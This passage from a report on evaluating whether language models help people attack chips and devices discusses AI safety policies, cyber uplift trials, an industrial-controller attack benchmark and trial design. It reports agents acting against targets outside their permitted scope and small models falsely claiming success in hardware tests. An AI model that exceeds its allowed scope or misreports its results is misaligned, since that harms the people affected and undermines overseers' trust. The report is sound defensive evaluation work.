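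Whether access or expertise is the main obstacle depends on the attacker. Access limits most outsiders, however good the model is. An insider who already has the right files may lack only expertise, and a model could make a large difference. How much this matters depends on how many such insiders would be willing to attack their employer or its customers, which none of these studies measures.

### Why attackers may stay with software

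An attacker who could make malicious hardware may still choose software. FitzPatrick argues in Securing Hardware's *hardware implants* that software offers plenty of ways to attack a system without designing silicon, building prototypes or leaving a physical object behind. Software also scales better. He writes that installing malicious hardware on 10,000 systems "starts out as an HR problem", whereas installing malicious software on them is a management problem.

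The same reasoning applies among hardware attacks. Huang's estimates range from a penny and a few seconds to hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work. In his talk slides, *A Measured Response to a Grain of Rice*, FitzPatrick (2018) asked companies whether they had considered attacks costing €5 or €100 before worrying about those costing €1 million. He earns his living from hardware security training and would benefit from more alarm, which makes his scepticism more persuasive. Maragkou and Jantsch observe that real attacks on hardware are less frequent than those on software, though public information about hardware attacks is limited.

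The usual reply is that attackers will prefer software only while it remains the easier target. If models help defenders find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, some attackers may turn to other targets. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the resources each stage of an attack requires, but they analyze only attacks through software.

Even if a model halves the cost of a chip attack, a software attack may still be much cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software attack on some target costs $10,000 and a chip attack with the same effect costs $500,000. Better defences would have to make the software attack more than 50 times as expensive before the chip attack became cheaper. If a model halved the cost of the chip attack, that factor would still be 25. Models can also make software attacks cheaper, which would raise the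 factor again.

Software attacks alone may not be enough for some targets. According to FitzPatrick's slides, hardware attacks can reach computers kept off any network and survive the owner wiping the machine. A well-funded attacker might pay the higher price for such a target. Even then, better software security would probably lead first to more of the cheaper hardware attacks, such as malicious USB devices.

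## Evaluations that would measure the risk

No published trial appears to have compared people's attempts to alter a chip or device with and without a language model. The closest is the 2023 study in which 15 people built a radio sensor, a harmless task. AI developers are well placed to run such a trial because they already test their models for dangerous abilities, but their safety policies do not single out hardware attacks for testing.

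### What developers test for now

Most large AI developers have published a policy that names the dangers they test for. Many also set thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None of the twelve lists hardware attacks as a separate danger.

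Some hardware attacks might count as cyberattacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes two cyber thresholds that members' policies typically share in some form. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. Neither threshold mentions hardware or firmware. The wording is broad enough to include an attack on firmware, but a test on a computer network would not show whether a model can help someone alter a chip's layout.

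The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what "significant" help means, and that their policies generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-funded attackers might use models. That omission matters for chips because many people with access to a design are already skilled.

The policies change quickly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber security and loss of control. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its model Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models at that level even during development. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls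 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A model that reaches a cyber threshold can probably help with firmware and with the software side of a malicious USB device. Reaching the threshold is much weaker evidence that the model can help with chip design.

Developers may also test hardware skills without listing them in a policy or publishing the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. For commercial or security reasons, the interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed.

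### Why refusal rates do not measure uplift

A 2026 benchmark found that models' refusals in hardware security are unreliable, according to the survey by Knechtel and colleagues. But even an accurate refusal rate would not measure how much a model helps an attacker. A refusal makes little difference if the attacker can find the same information in a textbook. Answers that are wrong or that the attacker cannot act on also make little difference, so a weak model that never refuses may provide no uplift. Much of the work in a hardware attack is also ordinary engineering, which there is no reason to refuse.

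Refusals can still reduce uplift by slowing people down. Researchers could measure this effect by giving one group the public version of a model and another group the same model without its safeguards. The difference in success between the groups would show how much protection the safeguards provide.

Existing trials are harder to compare because they handle safeguards differently. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) switched off. In a recent cybersecurity trial, half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

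### Recent trials in cyber security

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half had access to leading models and half had no AI.

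On the easiest attack, access to models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. The novices gained most on the early questions, so the models may have helped them more with starting than with finishing.

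RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer Claude models, running as agents, had solved every challenge. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the total cost was under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

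Participants in the original trial used 2025 models as chatbots, so this comparison combines the effect of better models with the effect of letting models run tools. Which contributed more hardly matters in practice. The trial's results were accurate for its participants, but within a month of publication they were a poor guide to what a novice could do.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to have an agent from the start. Each participant then spent eight hours looking for security flaws in an identical test network.

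| Result | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Found a flaw in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Acted against targets outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

This is strong evidence of uplift, though only for one agent on one network. The uplift was not universal, since the highest individual score came from a person without the agent. The agent working alone scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but it never got into the internal network. A hardware trial should therefore include runs by the model alone. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether the person adds anything, or whether a high score reflects many small successes that don't achieve the attack's main goal.

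### How many people a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. If *a* is the success rate without a model, *b* the rate with one, and *m* the average of the two, each group needs about *n* people:

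n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% requires (1.32 + 0.54)² ÷ 0.3², or about 39 people per group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% requires (0.337 + 0.145)² ÷ 0.01², or about 2,300 per group. Both models are useful to an attacker, but a trial of ordinary size would almost certainly miss the second model's effect, even though it doubles the success rate.

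Twenty people per group were enough for Yu and colleagues because the effect was so large. Detecting the rise they found in the internal network, from 15% to 65%, takes only about 14 people per group.

Hong and colleagues overestimated how many people in their biology trial would succeed without a model. They planned for 18.8% to finish the core tasks without a model and 40.4% with one, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. At 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A hardware team should therefore run a pilot first to measure the rate without a model, especially since nobody knows how often novices succeed at hardware tasks.

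The biology trial also cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 2,300 people in each group would cost about $57 million, although a larger trial might be cheaper per person. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, but money would also be a serious obstacle at this scale.

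### Scoring each step

If complete success is rare, researchers can learn more by measuring each step. Suppose a model raises success at the design step from 20% to 50%, and the other steps all succeed 5% of the time. The rate of complete success then rises from 1% to 2.5%. Detecting that change takes about 1,200 people per group, while detecting the improvement in design takes 39.

In a secondary analysis, Hong and colleagues found that people with access to language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, even though slightly fewer of them finished the whole sequence. The result is suggestive, but the steps are not independent evidence, because someone who fails an early step also misses the later ones.

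*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent with real equipment. It tested agents on four commercial industrial controllers connected to simulated processes. These controllers are small computers that operate machinery such as pumps and heaters. Each agent already had a network connection to the controller and had to push the process into a harmful state and keep it there. Five models made 240 attempts in total.

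| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed some data on it | 141 |
| Changed data that the process used | 137 |
| Caused a warning condition | 115 |
| Sustained the harmful state | 75 |

The final success rate was 31%, but the stages at which attempts failed are more informative. Of the failed attempts, 98 never read any data, 62 changed relevant data without achieving the final result, and almost none failed in between. Defenders could use this pattern to decide where extra protection would stop the most attempts. Success also varied by model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and the next best model succeeded in 15.

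The team tried to ensure that any failure was the agent's and not the equipment's. Before the test, they confirmed that each process stayed normal when left alone and that a hidden reference solution could reach the goal. They scored attempts from network recordings and process data and disregarded what the agents reported. Hardware tests need such checks because small models in the LoopHIL radio tests had falsely claimed success.

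*PLCBench* is more useful as an example of evaluation method than as evidence about malicious hardware. Its agents changed data on working controllers but never altered a circuit. It also had no human comparison group, so its results measure the agents' ability, not how much they would help a person.

Scoring by step creates two statistical problems. First, a model may change which participants reach a late step, so comparing only those who reach it loses the benefit of random assignment. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same prepared material at the start of each step. Second, more comparisons produce more false positives. If a team tests ten independent steps at the 5% level and the model affects none of them, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive. The team should therefore choose its main comparisons before it sees the data.

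### Designing a hardware trial

A useful hardware trial would include novices, software engineers and chip designers, and randomly assign people within each group. The software engineers deserve particular attention because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. An insider who understands only part of a chip is in a similar position.

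The groups without a model should have every other tool an attacker could use. Not all developers use this baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted in METR's comparison of policies, is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the group's devices and network, but 4 of its 76 members still reported using it occasionally. Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an "amnesty" at the end of the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

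Participants could be tested on harmless proxy tasks that use much of the same knowledge as an attack. They could make a specified change to an unfamiliar circuit without breaking its tests, find a planted fault in a circuit board, or get a layout through the manufacturing checks. The designs should be new and private, because a model may have seen public ones in training.

Proxy tasks leave out much of what a real attack involves. Volunteers receive the design files, which most attackers would have to obtain, and they do not risk prison or their jobs. A model is also less likely to refuse a harmless request, so the results may overstate the help an attacker would get from a model with good safeguards. But a determined attacker might spend months on a task that a volunteer abandons after a day.

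For chip designers, who may succeed with or without a model, the trial should measure speed. In a crossover design, each person does some tasks with the model and others without it, in random order. This removes much of the variation between people from the comparison, so the trial needs fewer experts. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of software developers repairing security flaws, uses this design and calculates that it needs 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect. The main risk is that people apply what they learn from the model to later tasks they do without it.

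The measured time should include checking and correcting the model's work, and the analysis should account for people who never finish. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so about 2.2 times as fast with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out novices who didn't finish, and AI may have affected which ones did.

METR warns that trials with experts will be substantially harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Defining success should be less of a problem in chip design, where standard software can check whether a design works and meets its timing limits.

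The biggest gap in the current evidence is whether language models help people conceal malicious functions in a chip design. Testing this requires professional verification teams, the engineers who check chips before tape-out. The teams could receive a mix of unaltered designs and designs with a harmless function that is missing from the specification. Some of the altered designs would come from people with access to a language model and the rest from people without it. The teams would use their normal methods without knowing which designs were which.

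This test would measure how often reviewers miss a change, whether they miss more of the changes made with a model's help, and how many false alarms they raise. It would need several teams, since a hundred reviews by one team would mostly measure that team's skill. Reviewers would also need a realistic amount of time, because a company may spend months checking a real chip. Companies might be reluctant to join a test that could expose weaknesses in their methods, so the organisers would probably have to keep participants' names secret.

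### Keeping up with the models

METR points out that a trial like the biology trial measures people's skill with AI as well as the model's ability, so it may underestimate what users could do after more practice. Its participants received four hours of training, but 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image to one.

This problem, known as elicitation, could be severe in chip design, where models do far better when they can see test results and try again. A trial that offered only a chatbot could therefore miss most of what a model can contribute. At least one group should have an agent connected to design tools, and enough time to learn how to use it. Meta similarly commits to testing a model together with the tools available in its planned deployment.

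The model may also change during the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still planning its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A developer can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version. Researchers can also use a downloaded model, which stays the same.

A fixed model version still goes out of date. Four new leading models appeared while the biology trial was running. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick automated tests of every new model in between. The trials would show how well the automated scores predict what people can do with the models. A similar approach seems sensible for hardware, which has many benchmarks but almost no trials with people.

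This schedule assumes that a developer can add safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. As METR acknowledges, that is not possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Its developer would have to test it thoroughly before release.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months in cyber security. If the gap is similar for hardware design, a year-long trial of a closed model could end after an equally capable open model has become freely available. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tests open-weight models on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technical non-expert to those that need an expert. A similar scale for hardware tasks would give an earlier, though rougher, indication than a trial of who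 might benefit from a new model.

### What to publish

A detailed report of a successful trial could help attackers, because the conversation in which a novice learned to alter a chip would make a good tutorial, as would a working set of expert instructions for an agent. Publishing the tasks would also spoil the test, because later models could train on them. To prevent this, Knechtel and colleagues recommend in their survey that test sets be private and keep changing.

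Other security researchers already hold material back. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system that plans attacks for cyber defence exercises, withholds source code that others could turn into ready-made attack tools. Researchers with a legitimate need can request more material, and the team decides case by case. Zhou and colleagues plan to release only the parts of *PLCBench* they consider safe, along with a version that runs entirely in software.

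Readers cannot judge a result when too much about the study is secret. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned a complex project. A hardware team could safely publish the number and background of its participants, the time allowed, the model version, the general type of task and the success rate at each step. It could show the designs and conversations to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The biology trial had an advisory board that assessed the risks and approved publication, although two of the trial's funders had representatives on it.

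### Results that should raise or lower concern

Some results would matter much more than others.

| Result | Effect on concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers alter an unfamiliar private design far more often with a model | Higher | Some insiders have access but lack this skill |
| Professional reviewers miss many changes made with a model's help | Higher | Concealment would no longer be a reliable bottleneck |
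| An open-weight model provides the same gain | Higher | Nobody can withdraw the model |
| Trained users of a current agent gain little, and a large trial rules out more than a small gain | Lower | Poor elicitation or bad luck is an unlikely explanation |
| Reviewers find nearly all the changes and raise few false alarms | Lower for attacks before tape-out | Existing checks would stop most attempts |
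| A small trial finds no significant difference | Little changed | The trial may have missed a real effect |
| A model refuses more often or scores higher on a public benchmark | Little changed | Neither measures what an attacker could achieve |

If none of 50 novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. That would be reassuring if only a few people ever tried, but much less so if thousands did.

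A large gain in skill would not mean an equally large rise in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the biology trial found that models made people five times as successful. For a processor trojan, the increase in risk might be smaller still, because the attacker would also need access to the chip.

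Developers and chip companies should agree on how they will respond to each result before a trial begins. METR argues that AI companies should also build their safeguards in advance, because they can take months to develop. A chip company might decide, for example, that if reviewers miss more than a set share of the altered designs, two engineers must independently approve every change to security-critical code.
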